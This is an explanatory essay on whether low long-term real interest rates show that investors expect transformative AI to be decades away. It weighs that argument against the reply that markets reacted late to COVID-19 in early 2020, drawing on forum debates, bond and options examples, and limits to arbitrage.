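# The COVID-19 reply to the interest-rate argument about AI timelines

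## The argument that low interest rates point to long AI timelines

The interest-rate argument about AI timelines uses government bond prices to estimate how soon investors expect AI to transform the world. AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A "short" timeline puts the date within about ten years. People who expected such a change soon would have little reason to save, whether they expected it to make them rich or to kill them, and a shortage of savings would push up long-term interest rates. At the start of 2023 those rates were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was a long way off, or they were making a very expensive mistake. A common reply is that investors do make such mistakes, and that many people saw them make one over COVID-19 in early 2020.

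Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument on January 10, 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*, a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, EMH for the efficient market hypothesis.) In November 2023 they released a preliminary academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, with more theory and much more data. Later versions are titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. The paper defines "aligned" transformative AI as AI that acts in line with human values and raises world economic growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual pace, and "unaligned" AI as AI that causes human extinction. The argument applies only to AI this extreme. In a 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin conceded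 that even 5% growth, which would be astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

### What a bond yield measures

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% in a year when prices rise 3% can buy only about 2% more afterward, and that 2% is what matters to someone deciding whether to save. Most bonds pay fixed sums of money, so calculating their real rate requires estimating the inflation investors expect, and estimates differ a lot. Inflation-linked bonds mostly avoid this problem because their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are already real rates. The US government has sold such bonds since 1997 under the name TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities). Their yields are an imperfect measure because they include a term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding a long-term bond,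 and because TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues think these distortions are probably not too large.

Inferring a forecast from a bond's yield also means trusting the people who trade the bond. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it. The hypothesis allows for prices to be wrong, as in hindsight they nearly always are, as long as nobody can tell beforehand whether they are too high or too low. A trader who could tell would buy or sell until the opportunity to profit was gone.

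As an example, Chow and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had jumped 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while shares in producers of other candidate metals had stayed flat. Lithium was the secret ingredient, and RAND suppressed his paper. But this example concerns a fact that some people already knew. Forecasting a technology decades ahead is a different task, and Chow and colleagues list tests of how well markets do it among the research they would like to see.

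The economist Eugene Fama described a further difficulty in 1970. Nobody can check whether a price is right without a theory of what the right price would be, so every test of market efficiency is also a test of that theory. A low interest rate could mean that investors do not expect transformative AI, that they have overlooked it, or that expecting it does not raise rates as the theory predicts.

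### Why abundance and extinction both raise the rate

Suppose a person is deciding whether to save one more dollar. Saving it costs the satisfaction that the dollar would have bought today, which economists write as u′(C₀), the marginal utility of today's consumption C₀. In return the saver has 1 + r dollars next year, each worth u′(C₁). The saver marks this future benefit down by a factor β for impatience and by the probability δ of still being alive to enjoy it. People adjust their saving until the cost and the benefit balance:

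u′(C₀) = βδ(1 + r) · u′(C₁)

This is the Euler equation, which in one form or another sits inside most modern models of saving. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and the usual way to write that down is u′(C) = C^(−σ). A higher σ means that the value of extra money falls faster as consumption grows, so people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time. Economists call this preference consumption smoothing. Putting the formula into the Euler equation and taking logarithms gives, to a close approximation, the Ramsey rule:

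r = ρ + σg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ, which equals −ln(βδ), combines impatience with the risk of death. (The November paper defines σ the other way up and writes 1/σ in its place.)

Aligned AI would raise the real interest rate by raising economic growth, g. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Someone who expects to be much richer in a few years has little reason to save now, so they will lend money only at a high rate. No real rate in the paper's data went above 5%.

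The prospect of unaligned AI raises interest rates through ρ. Chow and colleagues imagine a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct in a year, and who otherwise expects their income to stay the same. At 0% interest, a $10 loan has an expected cost of $5 to this person, because there is a 50% chance they won't have to repay it. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when the $20 due next year has an expected cost of $10. If everyone thought this way, nobody would lend at a rate below 100%.

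Interest rates are attractive as evidence mainly because the two effects move them in the same direction. People who disagree about whether advanced AI will be wonderful or lethal ought to agree about how expecting it would affect the real rate, so an observer can use the rate without settling their dispute.

### The model under uncertainty

The worked example assumes that everyone knows growth will be 30%. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues put probabilities into the Euler equation. Their baseline starts from a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who compared trends in computing power with an estimate of the computation a human brain performs and arrived at a median date of 2040 for transformative AI. They smooth this forecast into a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. If transformative AI arrives, they assume a 15% chance that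 it is unaligned and everyone dies, using a median estimate from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. Otherwise growth jumps to 30%. Before transformative AI arrives, the economy grows at 1.8% a year. The values of σ and ρ are the same as above.

With no prospect of transformative AI, the model's real rate is 1% + 1.8% = 2.8%. Under Cotra's timelines the 30-year rate is 5.9%.

That may look modest next to 31%. The reason is that, on these inputs, there is about a 37% chance that no transformative AI arrives within thirty years. In the other 63% of cases, a bond that matures at the end of the period is worth little to its owner, who is either dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. The bond's price today therefore falls to a little more than 37% of what it would otherwise be. Spread over thirty years, that cut adds roughly three percentage points a year to the yield.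 Because the bond is worth little whether the owner is dead or rich, the odds of alignment barely affect the result. Raising the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% moves the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The date matters far more.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timelines) | about 3 |
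| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. (By March 2026 it had reached 2.75%, as Halperin noted in the Mercatus Center interview.) In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so buyers were accepting a guaranteed loss of purchasing power for half a century. Nobody who saw a 50% chance of extinction or unlimited wealth within ten years should have wanted that bond. Chow and colleagues conclude that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of ten years or less, and that conclusion is hard to avoid if the theory is right.

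The evidence is much weaker for longer timelines. Even without AI, the model gives a rate 1.2 percentage points above the actual one. The paper attributes this to the model's simplicity, since it leaves out things like precautionary saving, and asks readers to look at the differences between scenarios rather than the levels. That is reasonable when the difference is six or thirteen points, but an error of 1.2 points is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The 30-year real rate also rose by two points during 2022 alone, which the paper attributes mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Interest rates at the end of 2022 could therefore have reflected a 20% chance of transformative AI within two decades without anyone being able to detect it.

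### Do growth expectations raise real rates?

Much of the November paper is an attempt to show that the Ramsey rule holds in practice. The simplest exercise plots yields on inflation-linked bonds against the growth that followed, using data from the United States (since 1999), Britain (since 1985), Australia (since 1995) and Canada (since 1991). Higher real rates went with higher growth over the next ten years and, in the two countries with enough data, over the next fifteen and twenty. Given the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, the fitted line predicts annual growth of 2.6%, though the authors advise against taking this literally. The data contain fewer independent observations than the plot suggests, because ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine of their years and the four economies tend to grow and slow together.

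A larger test uses growth and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, which Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters. Chow and colleagues subtract the inflation forecasts from ordinary ten-year bond yields, adjust for the risk that a government defaults, and test whether the resulting real rate moves when growth forecasts change. They run the same regressions on inflation-linked bonds where these exist. Across all the estimates, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth goes with a rise in the real rate of between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53.

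That average estimates σ in the Ramsey rule, and it is about half the value in the worked example. With σ at 0.5, growth of 30% would give a real rate of 16% instead of 31%, which would still be unmistakable. The bigger worry is how far the authors extrapolate from their data. To reduce noise, they dropped observations in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys (including them leaves the signs unchanged and most of the results significant). They then use changes this small to infer the effect of a 28-point jump. Changes in growth expectations also explain a tenth or less of the changes in real rates. The authors acknowledge this, but argue that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh the other influences.

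Neither exercise shows that growth expectations cause the higher rates. The authors planned to test this using announcements of important new patents, which change expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The paper's introduction describes this test as done, but the section for it contains only a one-sentence description and the words "In progress". *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) lists five earlier studies that found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates, and notes that those studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both. The term of the rate matters because a central bank that raises short-term rates slows growth for a year or two, which is the reverse of the long-run relationship.

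There is no direct evidence of how extinction risk affects interest rates, so the argument relies on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner, though the argument's proponents acknowledge that lower saving by some individuals may not change the interest rate of a whole economy.

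### Where the theory could fail

The November paper reviews the main families of economic models, including ones in which people cannot borrow freely and ones with overlapping generations, and finds that faster growth raises real rates in nearly all of them. The exceptions are cases in which growth does not make an extra dollar less valuable. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', a boom that lifts everyone gives nobody a reason to save less. New goods have a similar effect. Decker (2025) argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that if money will buy much better things in the future than it can now, people may want to save more, and AGI could arrive amid falling rates. Greater uncertainty about future income also encourages saving and lowers rates. In each of these cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

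Inequality is the most contested of the complications. Chow and colleagues argue that even if only a small elite expects to become rich, the elite's wish to spend early would set the interest rate, because asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), however, quotes the abstract of a model with unequal households in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The 2023 post presented the direction of the effect as common to every mainstream model, but models now disagree about it for aligned AI.

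### Why not stock prices?

Chow and colleagues advise against using the share prices of companies like Nvidia or Alphabet to judge what investors think of AI, though most people who want to know look there. Their main reason is that share prices can reflect only the good outcome. Extinction makes every share worthless, so if investors feared unaligned AI and hoped for aligned AI, prices would combine the two and nobody could separate them. Even in the good outcome, the profits may not reach today's shareholders. The company that builds transformative AI might be private, as OpenAI was, or might have promised to cap its profits, or a government might seize it.

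The remaining problem with share prices is that they also depend on interest rates. A share is worth its future profits discounted at the interest rate, and faster growth raises both the profits and the rate. Under the Ramsey rule, each extra percentage point of growth raises the rate by σ points, so if σ is above 1, the discounting outweighs the profits and share prices fall when expected growth rises. Economists disagree about σ. The authors cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a value of about 10, while their own regressions give about 0.5. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a paper from June 2023, draws the same conclusion from interest rates but also uses shares. It sorts companies into those that AI would replace, whose shares should be cheap, and those that sell what AI needs, whose shares should be expensive. This can work, but unlike using bond yields, it requires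 a separate judgement about each company.

### Long timelines or a market error

Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who trusts markets should treat low real interest rates as evidence that transformative AI is probably decades away. By their argument, anyone who still believes in short timelines has to think the bond market is badly wrong, and could make money by betting against it.

The direct way to bet on rising interest rates is to sell long-term government bonds short, which makes money if their price falls. Bond prices drop when rates rise, and the percentage drop is roughly the rise in rates multiplied by the bond's duration, a measure of how long the holder waits for the payments. Privately held US government debt came to about $17 trillion, with an average duration of four years, so a rise of three percentage points would wipe out around 12% of its value, or $2 trillion. Bonds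 with more than ten years to run account for slightly more than half of that loss, which gives the paper's figure of $1 trillion "lying on the table". A fund that holds only long inflation-linked bonds, with a duration of twenty years, would lose about 60%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he held a short position in 30-year bonds.

The other option is to borrow. A person who expects extinction or great wealth soon should value money now more highly than the market does, and can take out long-term loans at a rate that seems low and spend the proceeds, for instance on AI safety research. Borrowing does not depend on other investors changing their minds, whereas a short seller needs them to do so before the world changes and might run out of money while waiting.

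The authors lean towards trusting the market, because skilled traders rarely pass up profits this large. They call their argument the best available "outside view" of AI timelines, meaning a forecast that does not depend on detailed knowledge of the technology, but they also describe it as one of several models a forecaster should weigh. Some commenters on the post thought it more likely that traders had not considered transformative AI, and they cited COVID-19 as a precedent.

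## The reply that markets priced COVID-19 late

### Prices and what traders have considered

One commenter under the post by Chow and colleagues objected generally to inferring AI timelines from interest rates, because a market price can reflect only what traders have thought about. The commenter argued that stock prices predict companies' success fairly well because many traders study products, customers and managers, and those who do it well end up with more money to trade and so more influence on the price. Interest rates could predict transformative AI in the same way only if traders had estimated its probability and bet on their estimates, and the commenter thought they had not. The commenter expected that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find nothing about AI timelines and interest rates, and that the few traders who had considered the question would control too little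 money to move the price.

Others in the thread found this hard to believe, since AI was already one of the most hyped industries in 2022. They pointed out that employees of the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed transformative AI for years, and that the firm had apparently hosted a debate on how suddenly such AI might arrive. Another commenter replied that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

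A better objection is that traders lose money by ignoring a likely event just as they do by misjudging it, so they have good reason to look for whatever they are ignoring. Whether they look in time is an empirical question, and COVID-19 is supposed to be a case where they didn't.

The commenter who brought up COVID-19 quoted the writer Gwern, who called the pandemic "x-risk on easy mode" (x-risk means existential risk). Respected people such as Bill Gates had warned of a pandemic for decades, there were well-known precedents, preparing would have been cheap, and anyone could follow the spread of the disease case by case. If investors overlooked a danger that familiar, they could much more easily overlook transformative AI, which has no precedent and no daily case count. This is the strongest form of the reply, and it depends on investors having actually overlooked the virus.

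### Shulman's version

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, also thinks the market is wrong, though his explanation did not mention COVID-19. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview from June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the interest-rate argument and asked whether he expected rates to rise in the coming years. Shulman said yes, to the extent that investors notice what is happening. He reasoned that if AI makes it possible to double capital quickly, nobody with capital will lend it at an ordinary rate. The reason given in the 2023 post is mainly about people's wish to save.

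Shulman expected the valuations of AI companies and the firms that make their chips to move first. In the 2010s he and others had worked out which businesses would gain if his picture of AI was right. They included the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories. By 2023 these picks had generally beaten the market. But he said that if investors expected AI to send the world economy "skyrocketing into the stratosphere" within ten years, such companies ought to make up a large fraction of the value of all investments, and they were nowhere near that.

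He accepted that this contradicts the efficient market hypothesis. In his view the market is still updating, as the technology industry and universities did when they realized that they had invested far too little in computing power for AI. A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he said that TSMC and ASML were still underestimating demand from AI. He explained that chipmakers that build too much during a boom can go bankrupt in the bust that follows, so the survivors are cautious. This explanation doesn't depend on chipmakers failing to think about AI demand.

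Shulman's position is harder to test than the COVID-19 reply, because rising share prices could reflect either a market slowly correcting itself or one responding to new information. The pandemic was over quickly enough for people to compare what investors did with what those investors could have known.

### January to March 2020

| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 7 | Scientists in China identify the virus |
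| January 13 | First confirmed case outside China |
| January 26 | A post on the EA Forum puts the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year above 2% |
| January 30 | The World Health Organization declares a global emergency |
| February 2 | China's confirmed cases reach about 17,000 |
| February 6 | The news site Vox publishes an article warning that the outbreak may get much worse |
| February 19 | The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, reaches a record high |
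| February 20 | US stocks begin to fall |
| February 21 | For the first time, at least three countries besides China each report ten or more new cases in a day |
| February 24–28 | The Dow Jones, an older US index, loses 3,583 points, about 12% |
| March 23 | The S&P 500 reaches its lowest point, 34% below the record |

*How to Hedge a Coronavirus* reported shortly afterward that the week of February 24 was the Dow's worst since the financial crisis. In Institutional Investor's *How to Lose a Billion Dollars Without Really Trying*, the hedge fund manager Benn Eifert calls the whole sell-off the fastest and most violent in history apart from the crash of October 1987. Prices then recovered almost as fast, helped by a rescue from the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve that contemporaries put at $6 trillion.

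The U.S. stock market reached a record high on February 19, 2020, which is awkward for defenders of the market. The World Health Organization had declared a global emergency almost three weeks earlier, and shoppers had emptied some stores of face masks in New York and other North American cities in January.

### What investors made by betting on a crash

Some investors did act on the public evidence, and many of them used put options. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a stock index stands at 100, and $1 buys the right to sell it at 90 within the next three months. If the index drops to 70, that right is worth $20, twenty times what it cost. If the index stays above 90, the option expires worthless. Puts can also gain value before the index falls, because investors will pay more for them once they start to worry about a fall.

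The best-known winner was Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor whose puts were at one point worth about fifty times what he had paid. He sold most of them too late and lost 80% of his paper profits when the market rebounded, which still left him with about ten times his stake. Dai said afterward that he had underestimated how quickly the government and the central bank would respond, and had focused too much on epidemiology.

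Professional investors reached the same conclusion. Dymon Asia Capital, a hedge fund company, tracked Google searches in the US along with Chinese road traffic, flights and the availability of test kits, and compared the figures with earlier epidemics. Its investment chief, Danny Yong, said it had been clear that the market was underpricing the impact of the virus. Business Insider reported that the company's flagship fund gained 20% in February. This example weakens the idea that traders had not thought about the pandemic. Some traders had, using data anyone could collect, but they did not control enough money to pull the whole market down.

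Other famous gains are weak evidence of foresight. A strategy run by the fund manager Mark Spitznagel earned more than 1,000% in a matter of days, according to *How to Hedge a Coronavirus*. But his fund routinely holds options that pay off when markets plunge, whatever the cause. It had made over $1 billion on a single day in August 2015, and it would have profited from this crash without any view of the virus.

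Even the better-informed bets are weak evidence individually. Big institutions buy puts as insurance and usually pay more than the options turn out to be worth, so most people who buy them lose money. Those who bought puts during earlier scares that came to nothing have no successful trade to report. Several people did name the danger in advance and then profit from it, which is some evidence, but nobody knows how many others were just as confident about something that never happened.

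### Were ordinary observers ahead of the market?

The argument in the comments began when someone defended the market's record. This commenter wrote that the Dow had leveled off in early January and crashed from February 20, in line with what forecasters were saying and three weeks before the media and the general public caught up around March 12. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for predicting that advanced AI will kill everyone, replied that he had been there and remembered "watching this not happen". He added that many people in his circle on Twitter had seen the pandemic coming well before February 20, and that some had made large profits from put options.

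The journalist who had written the Vox article made the most detailed case that the market reacted late. Almost everyone the journalist knew had been worried long before the crash. On February 6 their household was already discussing what it would run out of if nobody could leave for weeks. The journalist conceded that at the end of January most of these people still thought containment more likely than not, and would not have bet confidently on its failure. But the journalist argued that prices should then have started to fall in early February, as containment became less likely, whereas they actually rose to a record and then crashed.

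That is a sensible standard. Stockpiling food proves little by itself, because a 10% chance of being stuck at home is reason enough to buy extra rice. But share prices should also drop a little when there is a 10% chance of a pandemic, even if nobody is sure one is coming.

The defenders answered that the alarmed observers had been fewer and later than they remembered. A commenter called SantaRKlaas had taken part in a mid-January 2020 forecasting tournament among rationalists, as people in the LessWrong community call themselves. Only one participant had given more than a 50% chance that the virus would kill 10,000 people. By this account the rationalists were ahead of the market "only by days". The tweets Yudkowsky linked to as proof dated from February 16 and 17. They included a guess by the economist Robin Hanson that the virus would overwhelm China within months while the rest of the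 world was still shutting it out, which was almost the opposite of what happened.

Another participant had looked into the question in April 2020 and found that discussion on LessWrong took off about a week after stocks began to fall. Among prominent rationalist bloggers, Jacob Falkovich published his warning in late February and Scott Alexander published his on March 2. The participant at first thought the market had been slow, but reconsidered after finding a daily list of confirmed cases. On February 21, Japan, South Korea, Italy and Iran each reported new cases in double figures. Investors had apparently been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading outside China, and sold as soon as they had it.

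This explains the timing well, but it doesn't rule out that the market reacted late. Prices in an efficient market should reflect the chance of an event before there is proof of it. A trader who thought in early February that proof was likely to come should have sold before it came, and enough such traders would have brought prices down early. The record high on February 19 could have been justified only if spread outside China still looked unlikely, or if a pandemic didn't seem very costly to companies.

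### How much should stocks have fallen?

Let q be the probability of a pandemic and L the share of their value that stocks would lose in one. While the outcome is uncertain, stocks should trade below their pandemic-free value by roughly q × L, or somewhat more because investors dislike risk. Suppose q was 30% in early February, which fits the journalist's description of containment as more likely than not. If L is 34%, the fall that actually followed, stocks should already have been about 10% lower, and failing to price in a gap that large is a serious mistake.

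L could be much smaller, because a share is a claim on many years of profits and a pandemic might destroy only the next two. A company that earns a steady $1 a year is worth $20 when investors discount future profits at 5% a year. Without the next two years of profits, it is worth about $18.14, or 9% less. With L at 9% and q at 30%, stocks should have been less than 3% lower in early February, and a few days of unrelated good news could easily hide that. This calculation is too optimistic, since pandemics also bankrupt companies and permanently break supply chains, but it shows that the same beliefs about the virus can justify very different share prices.

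Later events do not settle which figure was right. Lorenzo Buonanno, a commenter who agreed with most of the journalist's account, noted that someone who bought the S&P 500 on February 20, 2020 would have been up 20% by January 2023. He thought this made the market's calm look less irrational in hindsight, though much of that gain was inflation. Soon after the crash, Alexander described why it was hard to tell which price was correct. If it was the market's low point, February's fall was too small and investors did not get it right until mid-March. If it was the price after the recovery, February's fall was about right and March was an overreaction. Prices may also have been reasonable throughout while the news changed very fast, as it certainly did when the $6 trillion rescue arrived.

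A blogger at the economics site Econlib credited the rationalists with being ahead of most other people, and thought the episode should reduce confidence in the efficient market hypothesis, but "only a little bit". In the blogger's view, the hypothesis had already withstood stronger counterevidence in October 1987, when the Dow fell 22% in a day on which hardly anything happened.

### How late, and in which prices

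The lag in US stocks was at most about three weeks, measured from the declaration of a global emergency to the first day of selling, and zero if measured from confirmed spread in several countries. The market reacted about three weeks before the general public did. Prices were probably too high in early February, but how much too high depends on L, and no one has a good way to measure what a reasonable investor would have assumed about L at the time.

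The case against the options market is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing the right price for stocks. Anyone who bought puts in the middle of February only had to predict that other people would soon notice the virus and become nervous. That was much easier to predict than the depth of the recession or the size of the rescue, and Yudkowsky thinks that is why Dai's trade worked. Buonanno, who was more forgiving of the stock market, also guessed that options on volatility (which pay off when prices swing widely) might have been too cheap, though he thought a buyer would have needed precise timing.

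There is much less evidence that bond markets were late. Dymon did bet that bond prices would rise, which meant betting that interest rates would fall. But long-term real interest rates, which the 2023 argument relies on, were hardly part of the dispute. Yudkowsky thought investors were oblivious to COVID-19, yet he wrote under the same post that he had seen nobody predict how interest rates would move during the pandemic. In his view, a person who knew in January 2020 that the pandemic was coming could still have lost money trading on interest rates.

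## Whether a delay over COVID-19 implies a delay over AI

### Weeks against years

At worst, US stocks were about three weeks late in reacting to COVID-19. If investors were wrong about AI in January 2023, they had been wrong for much longer, since people had argued publicly for years that transformative AI might come soon, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been out since 2020. The mistake would also have been far bigger. Investors may have overpriced stocks by 3 to 10% in early February 2020. In the model from the 2023 post, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year real rate. After a rise of that size, a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would lose more than four-fifths of its value.

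A defender of the interest-rate argument can therefore admit that investors were slow in 2020 without weakening the argument much. But this defense assumes that investors need about the same time to absorb any public information. Chow and colleagues think of market efficiency in roughly this way. They find it useful to ask how quickly information spreads, and they think that for most things it spreads pretty fast. Even if investors took ten times as long over AI as over COVID-19, they would catch up in about seven months.

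The crash fits a different explanation, in which investors were waiting for proof that the virus was spreading outside China. If so, the length of the delay depends on when proof arrives, and the three weeks reflect how fast the virus spread. Proof of transformative AI might be a jump in economic growth, which could come decades after the first warnings and only shortly before the AI itself. Until then, an observer could learn very little from low 30-year rates.

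A commenter who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund wrote under the post by Chow and colleagues that traders don't price in events more than a year or two ahead. They ignore even events whose date everyone knows, the commenter said, such as the Y2K computer bug or a contentious election in Italy. Another commenter had asked friends in finance what 30-year bonds implied about AI, and concluded that they implied nothing, because the typical buyer was betting on where rates would be in five or ten years, when they planned to sell the bond. Many others, such as banks, bought government bonds because regulations required it.

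Halperin, who once traded inflation-linked bonds for a hedge fund, has since given a more mixed account of how far ahead investors look, in the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He said the payments a stockholder is waiting for are on average at least ten years away, so investors must have some view of the distant future. But he also said there is a lot of evidence that markets do worse with distant events. Four years before a US presidential election, prediction markets often give absurdly high odds to people who will never win. A trader could profit by betting against them, but would have to tie up money for four years, and a random swing in the odds might force the trader out before then. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

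So low rates are better evidence about the next few years than about the next thirty, and Halperin mainly uses them for the near term. He told the podcast that market prices make him substantially more confident that AI will not arrive as soon as the scenario *AI 2027* describes. This is reasonable as long as the signs of transformative AI appear a year or two in advance. Halperin accepts that interest rates would not move if ten people built the AI in a basement and told nobody, but he thinks leaks are more likely. He gave the example of research on coups the CIA organized during the Cold War, which found that shares in companies that stood to gain rose before the coups.

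### Precedents and public debate

Gwern argues that COVID-19 was the easy case because investors had seen epidemics before. Even so, they may have reacted late. In a talk, Manifold Markets' *What will March 2020 for AI look like?* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel added that the number of infected people grew exponentially and anyone could plot it. People say that AI is growing exponentially too, but Patel wasn't sure what they should put on the vertical axis. Researchers can now plot many measures of AI capability, but nobody can reliably convert them into economic growth, whereas a case count converts fairly directly into hospital admissions. Investors may therefore disagree for a long time about whether they have seen proof.

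Patel also noted that the virus disrupted ordinary people's lives immediately, and that AI might not require anything of them at first. He still found it plausible that opinion about AI would change within about three weeks.

However, investors have had much more time to think about AI than they had for a new virus. In a summary of the authors' replies to feedback, Chow, posting as tmychow, wrote that many people in financial markets were already thinking about these issues. The asset manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to between 30% and 50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the expectation that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

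These examples are striking, but they are only two investors. In 2025 Halperin told the Future of Life Institute podcast that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier. The skeptical commenters had said much the same in January 2023. Halperin thought the idea was now spreading quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin had inspired the original post, was running a hedge fund with a reported $1.5 billion and expected interest rates to rise once bond traders took notice. Investment banks were publishing reports on AI and long-run growth. But the latest ten-year growth forecasts Halperin had seen, averaged across banks and consultancies, were more or less unchanged.

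In principle, a small number of believers could be enough to move prices. Halperin stressed that a price reflects the view of the marginal trader, the one undecided between buying and selling, rather than the average opinion, and that people with better information have more reason to trade. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had disputed this in the 2023 comments. He argued that if most investors think AGI is far off, they will bet against anyone who pushes prices toward short timelines, and they have more money. One commenter who agreed with Shah guessed that people who expected AGI by the 2030s and invested accordingly controlled less than $1 trillion. The commenter also thought these investors would mostly buy shares in chipmakers and AI companies, which offered a better return on limited capital, so their opinion would show up in bonds last.

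The years of debate about AI may also be less of an advantage than they seem. Investors did not sell stocks during the decades of warnings about a pandemic, and they were probably right not to, because nobody could say which year it would come. General arguments that transformative AI is possible resemble those early warnings, whereas the reports from Wuhan in January 2020 were much more specific. When asked whether ChatGPT had been AI's March 2020, Patel doubted that it was even comparable to the lockdown of Wuhan.

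### When a correct bet pays

Wei Dai's put options made about ten times his stake within weeks. The bet on higher interest rates is slower and pays much less. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimated its return in the comments under the post by Chow and colleagues, with some help from another commenter. If long-term rates rise by two percentage points, a trader who has shorted bonds with a duration of twenty years gains about 40%. Until then, the trader pays the yield on the bonds, which was 3.5% at the time, and earns about 2.9% on cash. The bet returns about 7.4% a year before fees if the rise takes five years, and 1.4% if it takes twenty.

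The trader could also lose a lot while waiting. Todd pointed out that a recession might first push yields down by one or two points, which would cost the trader 20 to 40% when most other investments were falling too. Anyone who had placed the bet just before the pandemic would have seen long-term real rates fall below zero. The hedge fund trader similarly warned that a major terrorist attack, another pandemic or a nuclear war could ruin the position, even if its holder was right about AI. Dai himself objected to one version of the trade, a fund that triples the daily gains and losses from shorting bonds. He wrote that even a buyer who was completely certain rates would eventually rise would face major risk from the path they took.

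These are ordinary limits to arbitrage, and they explain why firms such as Jane Street don't make such bets. Jakob Graabak, another commenter, raised a problem specific to AI. He argued that markets absorb information well when the first person to notice something can make a lot of money from it. Someone who notices that transformative AI is near can't profit by waiting for it to arrive, because money will be useless to them by then. They have to bet that other investors will notice early enough to leave them time to enjoy the winnings. Graabak thought it quite possible that AI was about ten years away and that most people would realize this only one to three years beforehand. In that case, rational traders in a well-functioning market would leave rates low, and nobody would get a signal five years in advance.

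The last holder of the position gets nothing of value, so a trader who expects to sell it to a later believer has to ask who that person will sell it to. A commenter called Marcel D warned that this reasoning might keep people from making the bet at all. It applies fully only if traders agree on when the end will come. As long as they disagree, some will expect to sell in time.

Yudkowsky described how a bond trader who had heard of his views might reason. The trade is worth nothing if Yudkowsky is right, because everyone dies, and if he is wrong the trader loses money, is embarrassed and gets fired. So the trader does nothing, even after alarming news. Yudkowsky thought AI was harder for the market than COVID-19, a case "where nobody ever says 'oops' and the market never pays out". A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion post by Chow and colleagues,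 observed that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

The authors had several answers. In his summary, tmychow wrote that every trade depends on the price eventually reaching the correct level, so the objection would rule out betting against any wrong price. He asked critics to explain why this case was different. Graabak's argument provides an explanation. Someone who buys an undervalued share can keep it and collect the dividends, even if no other investor ever recognizes its value. A short seller of bonds seems to have nothing equivalent to collect.

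Halperin, posting as basil.halperin, argued that there is an equivalent. He imagined that Google would pay a $1 trillion dividend in 2030 and that investors did not know. Someone who bought the stock would profit either when other investors found out or when the dividend arrived. In the same way, someone who shorts bonds because the world will end in 2030 profits if rates rise first, and otherwise has a cheap loan they will never have to repay. The analogy works only if the short seller can spend the money. Brokers normally hold the proceeds of a short sale as collateral, and they demand more if the bond's price rises.

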